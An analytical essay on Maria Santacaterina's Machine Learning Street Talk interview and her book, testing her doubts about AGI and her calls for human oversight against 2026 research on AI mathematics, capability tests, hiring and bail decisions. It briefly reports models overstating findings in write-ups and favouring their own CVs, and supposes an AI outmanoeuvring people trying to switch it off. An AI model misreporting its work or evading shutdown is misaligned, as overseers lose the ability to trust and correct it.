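# Maria Santacaterina on Machine Learning Street Talk: AI, humanity and understanding

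## The episode, its guest and the book behind it

"Can Machines Replace Us? (AI vs Humanity)" is an interview with Maria Santacaterina, a business adviser and author, about what artificial intelligence can do and how much judgement companies and public institutions should hand over to it. The podcast Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST) published the episode, which lasts 2 hours and 32 minutes, on 6 May 2024. Tim Scarfe, who runs the podcast, conducted the interview. The podcast app Metacast's page for the episode, *CAN MACHINES REPLACE US?* (2024), includes MLST's full show notes, with a summary and a list of timed chapters.

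According to MLST's summary, Santacaterina holds that AI processes data without understanding it, and that it should assist people in healthcare, justice and business without making their decisions for them. She doubts claims that AI will reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that matches human ability across most or all intellectual tasks. Definitions differ, and much of the argument about AGI is over which one to use. She is just as sceptical of a technological singularity, a point at which machines surpass human intelligence in every respect. She and Scarfe agree that technology should leave room for human agency, people's capacity to form their own purposes and decide and act on them. Both also call for stronger AI governance, meaning the rules, oversight and accountability under which an organisation or a state builds and uses AI.

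Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST) began as a programme for specialists. An early description calls it "quite a technical podcast", the audio version of a YouTube channel run by Yannic Kilcher, Scarfe and Keith Duggar that interviewed people who had written machine learning papers. Another early description calls the show "ridiculously technical". By 2024 it also covered cognitive science, neuroscience and philosophy of mind, and Duggar had become a regular guest on a show that Scarfe ran. The notes for this episode mention only "Tim and Maria".

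The five episodes listed before Santacaterina's on Machine Learning Street Talk that spring covered mathematics, AI and biology. Paul Lessard explained how category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, might give neural networks a firmer theoretical basis, and Chris Bishop of Microsoft discussed his new textbook on deep learning. Connor Leahy, who heads the AI company Conjecture, talked about AGI and its risks. Thomas Parr presented active inference, a mathematical theory that treats living things as systems that keep surprise to a minimum, and the science writer Philip Ball talked about biology, mainly agency. Santacaterina was unusual among these guests in coming from the boardroom, but her interview also starts with life and agency before reaching AI.

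### Santacaterina's background

Her career has been mostly commercial. According to the notes for her appearance on Lasse Rindom's podcast The Only Constant, where she discussed much the same themes, she has more than 25 years' experience as a chief executive, senior executive and chief commercial officer for luxury brands and retailers, across more than 100 markets. A long list of her affiliations includes La Perla, Liberty and Osborne & Little, but does not specify what she did for each firm. She founded and runs Santacaterina Consulting, advises chief executives and boards, and holds an MA in international relations.

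These biographies are promotional and should be weighed accordingly, but they agree with one another, and none of them lists research or engineering work in AI. Santacaterina's experience is directly relevant to how large companies adopt new technology and what goes wrong when they do, but much less relevant to what happens inside a neural network. Her claims about machine understanding therefore have to be judged on her arguments.

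She is also linked to the practical side of AI governance through ForHumanity, whose short profile, *Maria Santacaterina*, lists her as a Fellow in Ethics and Risk. ForHumanity's *Code of Conduct* describes Fellows as volunteers with a record of exceptional commitment who guide discussions and help newcomers get involved.

ForHumanity is a charity that studies the downside risks of AI and other automated systems and looks for ways to reduce them. In AI, Data & Analytics Network's *Interview with Ryan Carrier, The Executive Director and Founder of ForHumanity*, Carrier said it had more than 2,200 members from 98 countries. He argues that people should accept AI tools as they are and get the most benefit from them by removing as much risk as possible. The charity does not campaign against the tools.

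ForHumanity's main project borrows from accountancy. Under the scheme in its *Independent Audit of AI systems*, volunteers draft criteria that a system either meets or fails. ForHumanity seeks government approval for the criteria where that applies, and outside auditors then check a company's system against them. ForHumanity hopes the public will trust an audited AI system roughly as investors trust audited accounts, provided the audits are regular, mandatory and independent of the company. It trains people for this work with courses that it first offered free, though it charged for the certification exams.

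The audit's pass-or-fail design is in slight tension with Santacaterina's writing, in which she objects to software that reduces decisions about people to a choice between two options. The two positions are compatible, because the audit passes or fails the company's system, not the person whose loan or job application goes through it. An auditor can give a yes-or-no answer on whether a bank told applicants that software assessed them, but it is harder to do so on whether the assessment was fair.

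### *Adaptive Resilience*

*Adaptive Resilience: How to Thrive in a Digital Era* (Santacaterina, 2023) explains at book length the ideas that Santacaterina brought to the interview. Wiley published it in October 2023 for board directors, chief executives and other senior managers. It is primarily a business book, and its stated purpose is to help these readers transform their companies so that profits grow while the "digital future" becomes fairer and more sustainable.

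The preface, which the bookseller Schweitzer Online reproduces, is broader than that. Santacaterina starts with the pandemic and the strain it put on company boards, then turns to socio-technical systems, which are arrangements of people, rules and software that work as a whole. In a bank's lending process, for example, software scores an applicant, a policy sets the threshold, and an employee may or may not have the authority to overrule the result. She writes that such systems now run a large part of life in finance, government and manufacturing.

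She complains that nobody built enough ethics into them. She takes her idea of ethics from the Victorian biologist Thomas Henry Huxley, who argued in an 1893 lecture that people arrived at a sense of justice through long cultural reflection. She says algorithms apply narrow mathematical rules to whatever data people feed them, and can carry errors and biases from that data into their results. Sometimes no one can explain how an algorithm reached a result, and the citizen it affects bears the harm. She also asks whether research towards a superintelligence should continue if people might be unable to stop what they had made.

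Santacaterina signed the book's preface in London on 6 February 2023, about ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. She describes an algorithm as a set of logical rules that picks option A or option B. That description fits a loan decision reasonably well but fits a language model poorly, because a language model learns from examples and produces open-ended text.

She says companies need adaptive resilience in response, and divides it into nine dimensions, each with its own chapter: Vision, Strategy, Culture, Growth, Innovation, Transformation, Governance, Sustainability and Evolution. Judging by the titles, the chapters move from a company's purpose, through how it changes, to its oversight and long-term future. Governance and Evolution are the longest chapters, at about 30 pages each, and the endnotes take up more than a fifth of the book's 384 pages.

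The definition of adaptive resilience varies by source. Her ForHumanity profile describes it as an approach for building "enduring value and values" in a company while technology disrupts its business. The preface describes it as something people must build deliberately, to prepare for surprises and to secure both the success of the enterprise and the survival of the species. The MLST show notes give the most useful definition, which is the capacity of people and enterprises to evolve and thrive under challenge, using technology responsibly and without undermining human values and capabilities.

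Much of this is older than the book. According to Sustainable Prosperity's *Economic Resilience*, the ecologist C. S. Holling introduced resilience as a scientific idea in 1973, and distinguished a system that quickly returns to its former state from one that absorbs a shock and persists in a different state. Neither definition suited economies, which keep changing, so writers on economics began to use "adaptive resilience" for a system's ability to keep its core functions while changing its structure and learning. Management scholars had taken up resilience too. The year before Santacaterina's book came out, *Towards Resilient Organizations and Societies* (Pinheiro, Frigotto and Young, 2022) brought together work on it from management, public policy, regional studies and organisation theory.

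The strategic advice is also familiar, at least as Blinkist's *Adaptive Resilience Book Summary* presents it. Executives have heard from many other people that they should plan for volatility and uncertainty, combine data with human insight, and put long-term value ahead of quick gains. Blinkist is a commercial service that condenses books, and its page is not a careful guide to this one, since part of it describes a self-help book about mental toughness.

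The last clause of the definition, about human values and capabilities, is distinctive. If an insurer replaces its claims assessors with software and comes through a recession in good health, it has shown adaptive resilience in the economists' sense, since it still pays claims and has only changed its structure. But it may have failed in Santacaterina's sense if nobody left in the firm can tell when the software is wrong. Her idea adds a condition on how an organisation may adapt, and that condition connects the management book to her arguments about AI.

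It also raises the question of what a board should do when preserving human skill costs money, which the definition leaves open. In the summary in library catalogues, Santacaterina denies that there is much conflict, claiming that acting on universal human values is best for every part of a business, "not least higher profits". This is a factual claim about how companies perform, and a firm that made lasting gains by cutting human review would be evidence against it.

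### The conversation in order

The written record of the interview is limited to the show notes, the book's preface and publisher's description, and one hostile listener review. Metacast offers a transcript, but only through its app. In the show notes, MLST summarizes the two-and-a-half-hour interview in seven paragraphs, giving Santacaterina's conclusions but little of her reasoning. The notes don't show which examples she used, where she conceded a point or how hard Scarfe pressed her, and she may well have argued in the recording for claims that appear there without support. MLST wrote the chapter titles, which may not reflect her wording.

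They do fix the running order and the time each subject received. The 24 chapters fall into five parts.

| Part | Starts at | Approximate length | Chapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life and agency | 0:00:00 | 40 minutes | Intro to Book; What Life Is; Agency; Tech and Society; System 1 and 2; We Are Being Pigeonholed; Agency vs Autonomy; Explanations |
| Human and machine intelligence | 0:40:24 | 24 minutes | AI Reductionism; How Are Humans Intelligent; Semantics; Emotive AI and Pavlovian Dogs |
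| Organisations | 1:04:05 | 28 minutes | Technology, Social Media and Organisation; Systems Are Not That Automated; Hiring; Subjectivity in Orgs |
| AGI | 1:32:28 | 26 minutes | The AGI Delusion; GPT-laziness Syndrome; Diversity Preservation |
| Ethics | 1:58:24 | 34 minutes | Ethics; Moral Realism; Utopia; Reciprocity; Tyranny of Categorisation |

After three minutes on the book, Scarfe and Santacaterina spend a quarter of an hour discussing what life and agency are. The first chapter with "AI" in its title comes forty minutes in. Starting with life and agency makes sense for someone who thinks that purposes belong to living things, and it explains why agency and autonomy have their own chapter. Engineers call a machine autonomous when it runs without supervision, but a delivery robot can do that with only the purposes its makers gave it. Scarfe and Santacaterina spend about a minute on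 "System 1 and 2", the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's terms for fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking.

The second part starts with reductionism, the practice of explaining a whole entirely through its parts. Santacaterina had already warned in the preface against assuming that partial knowledge of the brain's structure explains the mind. The speakers then spend ten minutes on human intelligence, but only a minute and a half on semantics, the study of meaning. That is brief for the subject on which her denial of machine understanding most depends, although the two may have returned to it under other headings. The dogs in the next title are the ones the physiologist Ivan Pavlov trained to salivate at a signal.

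The conversation then turns to organisations, a subject Santacaterina knows from work. The chapter on technology, social media and organisation is the longest in the episode, at over 14 minutes, while the discussion of hiring lasts three minutes.

The AGI chapter takes 13 minutes. The next chapter is called "GPT-laziness Syndrome", which could mean at least two things. It may refer to users' complaints the previous winter that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had become lazy and was leaving tasks half done. It could just as well refer to people who let a chatbot do their thinking, which would be closer to Santacaterina's worry about overreliance.

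The last part is mostly philosophical and includes moral realism, the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone believes about them. Under ethics, MLST's summary also lists the practical problems of privacy, misinformation and unintended discrimination, and Scarfe and Santacaterina agree that AI without proper safeguards could make them all worse. In the final 11 minutes, titled "Tyranny of Categorisation", they return to the sorting of people into types, which they discussed in the first half hour under "We Are Being Pigeonholed". Santacaterina closes by asking for a balanced approach to adopting AI that puts human well-being ahead of technical progress, and refers listeners to her book for more.

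## Whether machines can understand, create or match human intelligence

Santacaterina's doubts about artificial general intelligence rest on an argument that survives only in pieces, some in MLST's summary of the interview and some in the preface to her book. In order, it goes roughly like this:

1. AI processes data by applying formal rules to it.
2. AI has no consciousness, empathy or intuition.
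3. So AI cannot understand anything, or come up with new meaning or ideas, in the way people do.
4. So no machine can fully replicate or replace human intelligence.
5. So claims that AGI or a technological singularity is coming are not credible.

The conclusions come from the show notes on Metacast's page. The inference marked by "so" is partly a reconstruction, although according to the notes, she doubts AGI because of the complexity of human intelligence and consciousness. The argument also draws on the preface, where she describes algorithms as logical rules and warns about our partial knowledge of the brain. She also writes there that algorithms need computable data and are "not yet general enough" for the nuances of natural language, and that computers imitate some of the brain's structures without reproducing human thought.

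The argument mixes claims about inner experience, understanding and ability. A machine has inner experience if there is something it is like to be that machine. For example, it understands a contract if it can explain the terms, notice that two clauses conflict and work out how the contract applies to a case the drafters never considered. Its ability is the set of tasks it can complete. IBM's Deep Blue was able to beat the world chess champion in 1997, but hardly anyone thinks it had inner experience.

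Moving from one of these claims to another takes an extra premise. The argument that AI doesn't understand because it only processes data assumes that following rules never amounts to understanding. The philosopher John Searle defended that premise with his "Chinese room" thought experiment, in which a man who knows no Chinese uses a rulebook to answer written questions so well that people outside the room take him for a Chinese speaker. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Critics reply that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Even if Searle is right, the room still produces good answers.

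People usually define AGI by what it can do, which is a problem for the last step of Santacaterina's argument. To rule out AGI, she needs the premise that some human abilities are impossible without consciousness or understanding. If she defined intelligence to include consciousness, her conclusion would follow immediately, but it would not address whether a machine could do the work of a lawyer or a physicist, which is much of the debate about AGI.

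Empathy and intuition each involve both an ability and a subjective experience, and a machine might acquire the ability without the experience. For example, a nurse who notices that a patient is frightened is using a skill, but she also feels something for the patient.

The appeal to the brain is weaker. The brain is only partly understood, which is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims that a neural network explains the mind. The linguist Emily Bender has a similar worry in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). She recounts how earlier writers compared the nervous system to hydraulic machinery, a piano and telephone wiring, and treats the computer as the latest such metaphor. But not knowing how the brain does something doesn't show that a machine can't do it in another way. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*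 (2026), recalls that AI researchers once tried to program human psychology into their systems, and that learning from data worked better. If nobody knows what in the brain produces understanding, it is also hard for Santacaterina to be sure that a machine lacks it.

### What AI did in 2026

The claim about ability is the easiest to test, and the most striking evidence comes from mathematics. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that the important zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line. If so, the number of primes below any given point stays very close to a known estimate. Mathematicians had long known that the zeros lie within 1/2 of the line. Aaronson (2026) mentions in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that AI had already cut this distance to 3/8. In August Anthropic described a partial result that its model Claude reached as a by-product of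 trying to prove the full hypothesis.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. It is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis rather than an easier variant, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof.

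*AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports Alpöge's account that he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) calls the result amazing but denies that it shows AGI has arrived, arguing that AGI would not have needed a brilliant mathematician to steer it for months. His argument is fair for this proof but less convincing as a general point about how much help AI needs, because OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October, most of them from a single prompt, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

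OpenAI also produced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of another prize problem, and the other half, known as the mass gap, was still open in late November. A committee of physicists examined the work. In their report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered as a test was slightly too weak to show that the theory was really Yang–Mills. The proof passed the stronger tests they devised, but they also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests.

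This episode partly supports Santacaterina's view on meaning. A computer can determine whether a formal proof is valid, but physicists had to judge whether the theorem meant what OpenAI had announced. However, this only shows how people divided the work in one case, and a model might also have spotted the weakness if someone had asked it to look.

Do these proofs contain new ideas? Santacaterina's denial resembles one Ada Lovelace made in an 1843 letter, which Bender quotes. Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate any thing" and could do only what people knew how to order it to perform. But nobody knew a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so nobody knew how to order a machine to prove it. Whatever Claude contributed, it could not have copied the finished argument from its training data.

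Mitchell was asked about an earlier AI solution to the unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. The solution joined two areas of mathematics in a way people had hardly tried. A sceptic can still call this recombination, but Mitchell said she considers it creative to bring two unexpected things together and get something that works. It also reminded her of EURISKO, an early program by Douglas Lenat that generated hundreds of combinations of mathematical ideas. Most were junk, and a person had to pick out the interesting ones. Lean now does part of that sorting by rejecting invalid steps, but it can't tell whether a theorem is interesting.

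The claim that "AI cannot produce new ideas" is false if a new idea means a correct result that nobody had before. The more cautious claim, that AI cannot produce new meaning "as humans do", is harder to refute. Alpöge published no paper that people could read. Landymore (2026) puts the written argument at 60,000 pages in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, after Alpöge admitted that he was joking when he first said 250,000. Janna Levin, the physicist who co-hosts Mitchell's interview, suggests that a computer's discovery hardly counts as one until someone puts it in a form people can understand. By that standard, much of the work on the Riemann hypothesis is still to come. The proof's unreadability limits what people have learned from it, but doesn't show that the machine was incapable of having an idea.

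### How far this is from AGI

Outside mathematics, the record is more mixed. The research group Epoch AI built a test called InnovationEval, in which models try to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent human paper they have never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that the best attempt, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's gain, despite thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, according to Owen's full report of the same title (2026), and the models' write-ups overstated their findings. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method, so their scores are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

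Epoch also tested six models, including the two at the top of its overall capabilities index, on tasks from its own office. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. If AGI means matching people across most or all intellectual work, this is good evidence that the public models of November 2026 had not reached it.

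But Santacaterina makes the stronger claim that machines *cannot* fully replicate human intelligence. A low score shows only what a model failed to do on a certain date, and such scores go out of date quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, adds that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

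The singularity requires more than AGI. In the usual story, AI becomes good at improving AI, and each generation builds a better one until they far exceed human ability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for anything that has a definite test, including "make AI better at making AI". InnovationEval is some evidence against this for now, because the models did badly even though an improvement in training is fairly easy to measure. But both developers have since released stronger models, and one invented technique is a small sample. It is reasonable to doubt on this evidence that a singularity is imminent, but certainty that it can never happen would require a different kind of argument.

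None of these results settles whether any AI is conscious. Lean checks a proof the same way regardless of who or what wrote it. To infer inner experience from a successful proof, someone would have to show that only a conscious being could have produced it. Failure isn't good evidence that a model lacks consciousness, since most people would score zero on InnovationEval despite being conscious. Asking the model doesn't help much either, because it learned to write from people who often describe their feelings. Santacaterina may well be right that AI has no inner life, but neither she nor her opponents can settle the question from its performance.

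### The dispute over understanding

People disagree about whether understanding is a matter of experience or of ability. Christopher Summerfield, a cognitive scientist at Oxford who appeared on MLST about a year after Santacaterina, treats it as a kind of ability, though he would once have shared part of her view. In *How AI Learned to Talk and What It Means*, Summerfield (2025) says he used to think that a system could not know what a cat is without seeing one. He now thinks a model can learn nearly everything it needs for an intelligent conversation from words alone, and he calls this perhaps the most astonishing scientific discovery of the century.

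Summerfield is broadly a functionalist: he judges a mental process by what it does, not what it is made of. If a machine reasons like a person, he sees no point in refusing to call it "reasoning". He also has some evidence beyond behaviour, because patterns of activity in artificial networks resemble those that neuroscientists find in the brains of monkeys and people. He thinks shared principles of computation are the simplest explanation. He doesn't infer that AI has human motives or deserves the same moral treatment as a person.

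He calls people who reserve such words for humans "exceptionalists", and considers their position defensible but ideological. Santacaterina nearly fits this description. But the label is a little too convenient, since someone can base their denial that machines understand on an argument such as Searle's, and that argument needs an answer.

Bender would give Santacaterina more support. She holds that language models only manipulate linguistic form, and that users supply the meaning. In her account, readers understand a text by imagining a mind behind it and working out what the writer must have been trying to convey, rather than by extracting a meaning contained in the words. They do this by reflex, even when there is no mind. For example, Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, published in 1966, was a simple chatbot that turned "You hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you?", yet his secretary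 asked him to leave the room while she talked to it.

Bender's point about what users read into a chatbot's sympathy is a strong reason not to treat fluent conversation as proof of understanding. It explains the Riemann proof poorly, because a Lean checker rejects an invalid step whatever a reader imagines. Bender wrote in January 2026, months before that result. Aaronson's title mocks "stochastic parrots", the phrase that she and her colleagues coined in 2021 for language models. The joke works against the idea that the models can only produce plausible imitations, but it doesn't answer her point about users.

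One of Bender's examples shows where she and Summerfield disagree. To translate "The police denied the protestors a permit because they feared violence" into French, a translator has to decide who "they" are, because the French pronoun has a gender. If "feared" is changed to "advocated", "they" refers to the protesters instead of the police. Bender accepts that software can approximate the choice from surface patterns, but says that in general it takes an understanding of the text and some social knowledge. For a functionalist, a system that kept making such choices correctly in unfamiliar cases would have that understanding. No number of correct translations will settle this disagreement, but researchers can look for cases where an approximation fails.

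This is more or less what Mitchell proposes. She doesn't treat understanding as one thing, and mentions a philosopher who divided it into 25 types. She also separates performance from competence. A student who has memorised a solution performs well until the teacher changes the problem slightly. Mitchell says that a chatbot can write a coherent short story and then fail in odd ways when someone asks about it. Another AI system answered questions about diagrams in scientific papers, and kept answering them after researchers removed the diagrams, because something in the wording of the questions had given it the answers.

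Mitchell and Summerfield both bring up Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. It was reading unconscious signals from the people around it, and it failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. Summerfield insists that today's models are not just doing the same, while Mitchell wants controlled experiments before anyone says so. The Riemann proof comes close to being such an experiment, because Alpöge could steer Claude towards promising areas but couldn't have signalled a proof he didn't know himself.

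That makes it hard to deny that the models have real competence in mathematics. Mitchell doubts that this competence will carry over to everything else. Deep Blue's victory did not lead to much outside chess, and many questions in science are badly formulated and have no proof to check.

What remains of Santacaterina's denial is probably closest to a distinction between kinds of task that Salvaggio (2026) draws in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*. Code either runs or it doesn't, so a machine that behaves as if it can code is about as good as one that can. The point of other writing is that somebody means it. A model can produce an account of being beaten by the police, but it has never felt a baton in its back. This distinction gives a fairly clear sense to the "intrinsic meaning" that Santacaterina says AI lacks, without depending on AI being bad at anything.

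### A superintelligence that people could not stop

In the preface, Santacaterina says that computers fail to replicate the complexity of human thought. She soon asks whether to pursue a superintelligence that people might be unable to stop. That concern is odd if machines can't match human intelligence.

One way to reconcile the passages is to read her question as a precaution. She could think superintelligence unlikely and still oppose trying to build it. The preface is consistent with this reading, since she writes there that computers are "only just beginning to learn". MLST's summary of the interview fits it less well, because in that account she argues that machines cannot fully replicate or replace human intelligence. Her view may have hardened in the fifteen months between the two, or the summary may have oversimplified it.

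The better way to reconcile the two claims is to attribute the danger to a machine's abilities. A system with no inner life could still find weaknesses in a bank's computers, copy itself or outmanoeuvre the people trying to switch it off, if it had the skill. Yudkowsky's warning about the Riemann proof doesn't require Claude to feel or understand anything. On this reading, Santacaterina can say without contradiction that a machine will never think as people do and that it might still become too powerful to control.

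But if a machine without consciousness could surpass people at whatever matters for control, its lack of consciousness is no reason to dismiss AGI. Santacaterina's scepticism would then have to rest on what machines fail to do, as in Epoch's tests, and she would have to revise it as they improve.

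## AI in companies, hospitals and courts

Santacaterina argues that AI should assist human judgement in healthcare, justice and business without replacing it. This advice does not depend on whether machines can think. A bank could accept that a language model fully understands a loan application and still want a person to decide. In MLST's notes on Metacast's page, she warns that systems often work from past data, so their decisions can be outdated or wrong unless someone manages them carefully. She also thinks that trying to automate or standardise complex human decisions is misguided and could dehumanise people.

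She adds in the book's preface, on Schweitzer Online, that companies collect personal data indiscriminately and don't disclose the risks of unexplainable systems. She thinks people might have avoided the worst results if they had decided what was "truly desirable" before building anything. Few people would object to this in principle, but applying it is harder. Hiring is a good place to try because researchers have recently obtained data from real hiring systems.

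### Learning from past decisions

Data goes out of date when the world changes. If a hospital trains a model to predict emergency admissions and then opens a walk-in clinic, the forecasts will be too high until the hospital retrains the model on newer records. Retraining doesn't help when the records are recent and accurate but describe unfair decisions.

An invented example shows why. A company's managers hired 40 of 100 applicants from Group A and 20 of 100 from Group B, although the two groups were equally able. The company trains a model on those decisions to predict whether a manager would hire an applicant. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example gives the model only each applicant's group, so it scores everyone in Group A at 0.4 and everyone in Group B at 0.2. The company then sets a cut-off of 0.3, so everyone in Group A gets through and no one in Group B does.

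The model's scores match the managers' record exactly. The managers favoured Group A by two to one, but the cut-off passed everyone in Group A and no one in Group B. A real model would use many more facts about each applicant, so the split would rarely be this complete, but any cut-off can widen a gap in the same way.

Suppose the company adds a human reviewer. If she sees only the applicants who passed, she can turn down weak candidates from Group A, but she never sees anyone from Group B. If she also reads the rejected applications, she can accept some of them. But if she is one of the managers whose decisions trained the model and judges as she did before, she will again hire about 20 of the 100 from Group B. Her review repairs the harm from the cut-off but not the original unfairness. To fix that, the company would have to predict something else, such as performance after a year in the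 job, but it has performance records only for people its managers chose to hire.

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied a real system with some of these features. They analysed about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, all of which went through one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database, so the model favoured applicants who played like those employees. Pymetrics recommended applicants who scored above 0.5.

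US regulators may investigate when one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's and the gap is statistically significant. Across all applications, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the four-fifths threshold. Pymetrics tries to remove bias from every model it builds, but when Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately, 10.6% of positions failed the test for Black applicants. About a quarter of all applications from Black applicants went to those positions.

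The researchers didn't test whether the scores predicted good work, so the gap doesn't prove that equally able people lost out, as they did in the invented example. There is also evidence of discrimination by human screeners. In an earlier experiment that Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed, researchers sent fictitious CVs to 108 large US companies and found discrimination against applicants with distinctively Black names in 7% of positions. The two percentages measure different things, but they give no reason to think that people were fair before companies started using the software.

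The clearer difference is in repeated rejections. In the CV experiment, a rejection by one company was a poor predictor of the next company's decision. With pymetrics, the same people were rejected repeatedly more often than chance would predict, and 4% of those who applied for ten positions were recommended for none. In a simulation, applicants had to try 25 positions to be almost certain of at least one recommendation, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. A low score in the pymetrics games could count against someone at one employer after another for 330 days, whereas a prejudiced manager would deny them only one job. This is a fairly precise version of Santacaterina's complaint about standardisation.

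Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, found that language models are biased towards CVs they wrote themselves over CVs of the same quality that people wrote. This bias doesn't come from old hiring decisions. An applicant who writes her own CV could lose to one who happened to use the employer's model.

Her objection to indiscriminate data collection is reasonable on privacy grounds, but collecting less data makes unfairness harder to find. About 60% of the pymetrics applicants had no race on record, and Bommasani and colleagues had to leave out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. Denmark's largest job portal, Jobindex, stopped asking new users for their gender in 2021 so that recruiters couldn't take it into account. Researchers later had to guess many users' gender from their first names to check whether its system treated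 women fairly.

### What a human reviewer adds

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) supports Santacaterina's view. Kaya and Bogers studied 58,765 vacancies for which Jobindex recruiters could either start from a list of AI recommendations or ignore it and search the CV database themselves. They divided the rate at which women were picked by the rate for men, so a ratio of 1 means parity and a lower ratio means women were picked at a lower rate than men.

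| Who chose the candidates | Women's rate relative to men's |
|---|---|
| AI alone (its top recommendations) | 0.70 |
| Recruiters alone | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who looked at the AI's list first | 0.85 |

Most of the benefit came from the candidates recruiters found themselves after reading the list. Those candidates had a ratio of 0.88, compared with 0.79 for the ones recruiters took from the list. Recruiters decided when to consult the AI, so the vacancies in the two human groups may have differed in other ways. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the candidates suited the jobs.

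*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports a much less encouraging experiment. The researchers gave 528 people four minutes to choose three of five candidates for a job, sometimes with recommendations from a simulated AI. Without the AI, or when it favoured neither group, participants picked white and non-white candidates at about the same rate. When the AI recommended only candidates from one racial group for a high-status job, participants favoured that group about 90% of the time. Even people who thought the recommendations were poor tended to shift their choices towards them.

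The participants in this experiment were mostly not professional recruiters, which may explain part of the difference. But they also had only five CVs and the AI's opinion to go on, while the Danish recruiters could search more than 180,000 CVs. If that explains the difference, a company gains little from a reviewer who can only approve or reject what the software presents.

Applicants don't always value the human part of hiring. Chicago Booth Review's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* describes an experiment in which Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel assigned 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs to an interview with a person, an interview with a voice AI, or a choice between them. People made the hiring decision in every case. Applicants whom the AI interviewed were 12% more likely to get an offer and 17% more likely to be in the job after 30 days. About 80% of those who had a choice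 chose the AI, and applicants reported half as much gender discrimination from it as from human interviewers. The experiment fits Santacaterina's rule that AI should assist while people decide, but it counts against her suspicion of standardising, because these applicants apparently either didn't find a standard interview dehumanising or minded it less than an interview with a person.

Courts provide a stricter test, because researchers can compare a judge's decision with what the defendant later did. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial at bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. A risk score used a person's age and criminal history to estimate how likely they were to miss court or commit a new crime, and a formula turned the score into a recommendation for or against cash bail. The judge saw the recommendation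 in a random half of nearly 1,900 cases.

Seeing the formula's recommendation made the judge agree with it about 5.6 percentage points more often, but did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Following the formula automatically would have been worse, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have caused no trouble. So the trial supports Santacaterina's opposition to replacing judges, though it also suggests that this tool was not much use as an aid.

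Human review can add errors too. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail judges in a US city who could overrule an algorithm. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

In their research review in *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report that the better of these judges were less likely to release people with violent charges or aggravating circumstances. The weaker ones jailed people for having an out-of-state address, which predicts very little. This explanation of the difference is tentative because the sample had only 62 judges.

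A rule that a human must have the last word gives both kinds of judge the same power. A court would have to score its judges to keep the good overrides and discourage the bad ones, and Santacaterina might not welcome that much measurement. But leaving judges unscored isn't obviously more humane. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research in which judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk of misconduct nearly as often as those with a 48% risk, and other studies in which asylum outcomes varied enormously depending on the judge.

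### Where AI does the whole job

Santacaterina says AI *should not* replace human judgement, which is different from saying it can't. Still, the better AI gets at a job, the more an organisation loses by insisting on a person. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent managed 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. AI still falls short on most of the projects, but a company that kept it in a supporting role in 2025 because AI couldn't do the work would need a different reason now.

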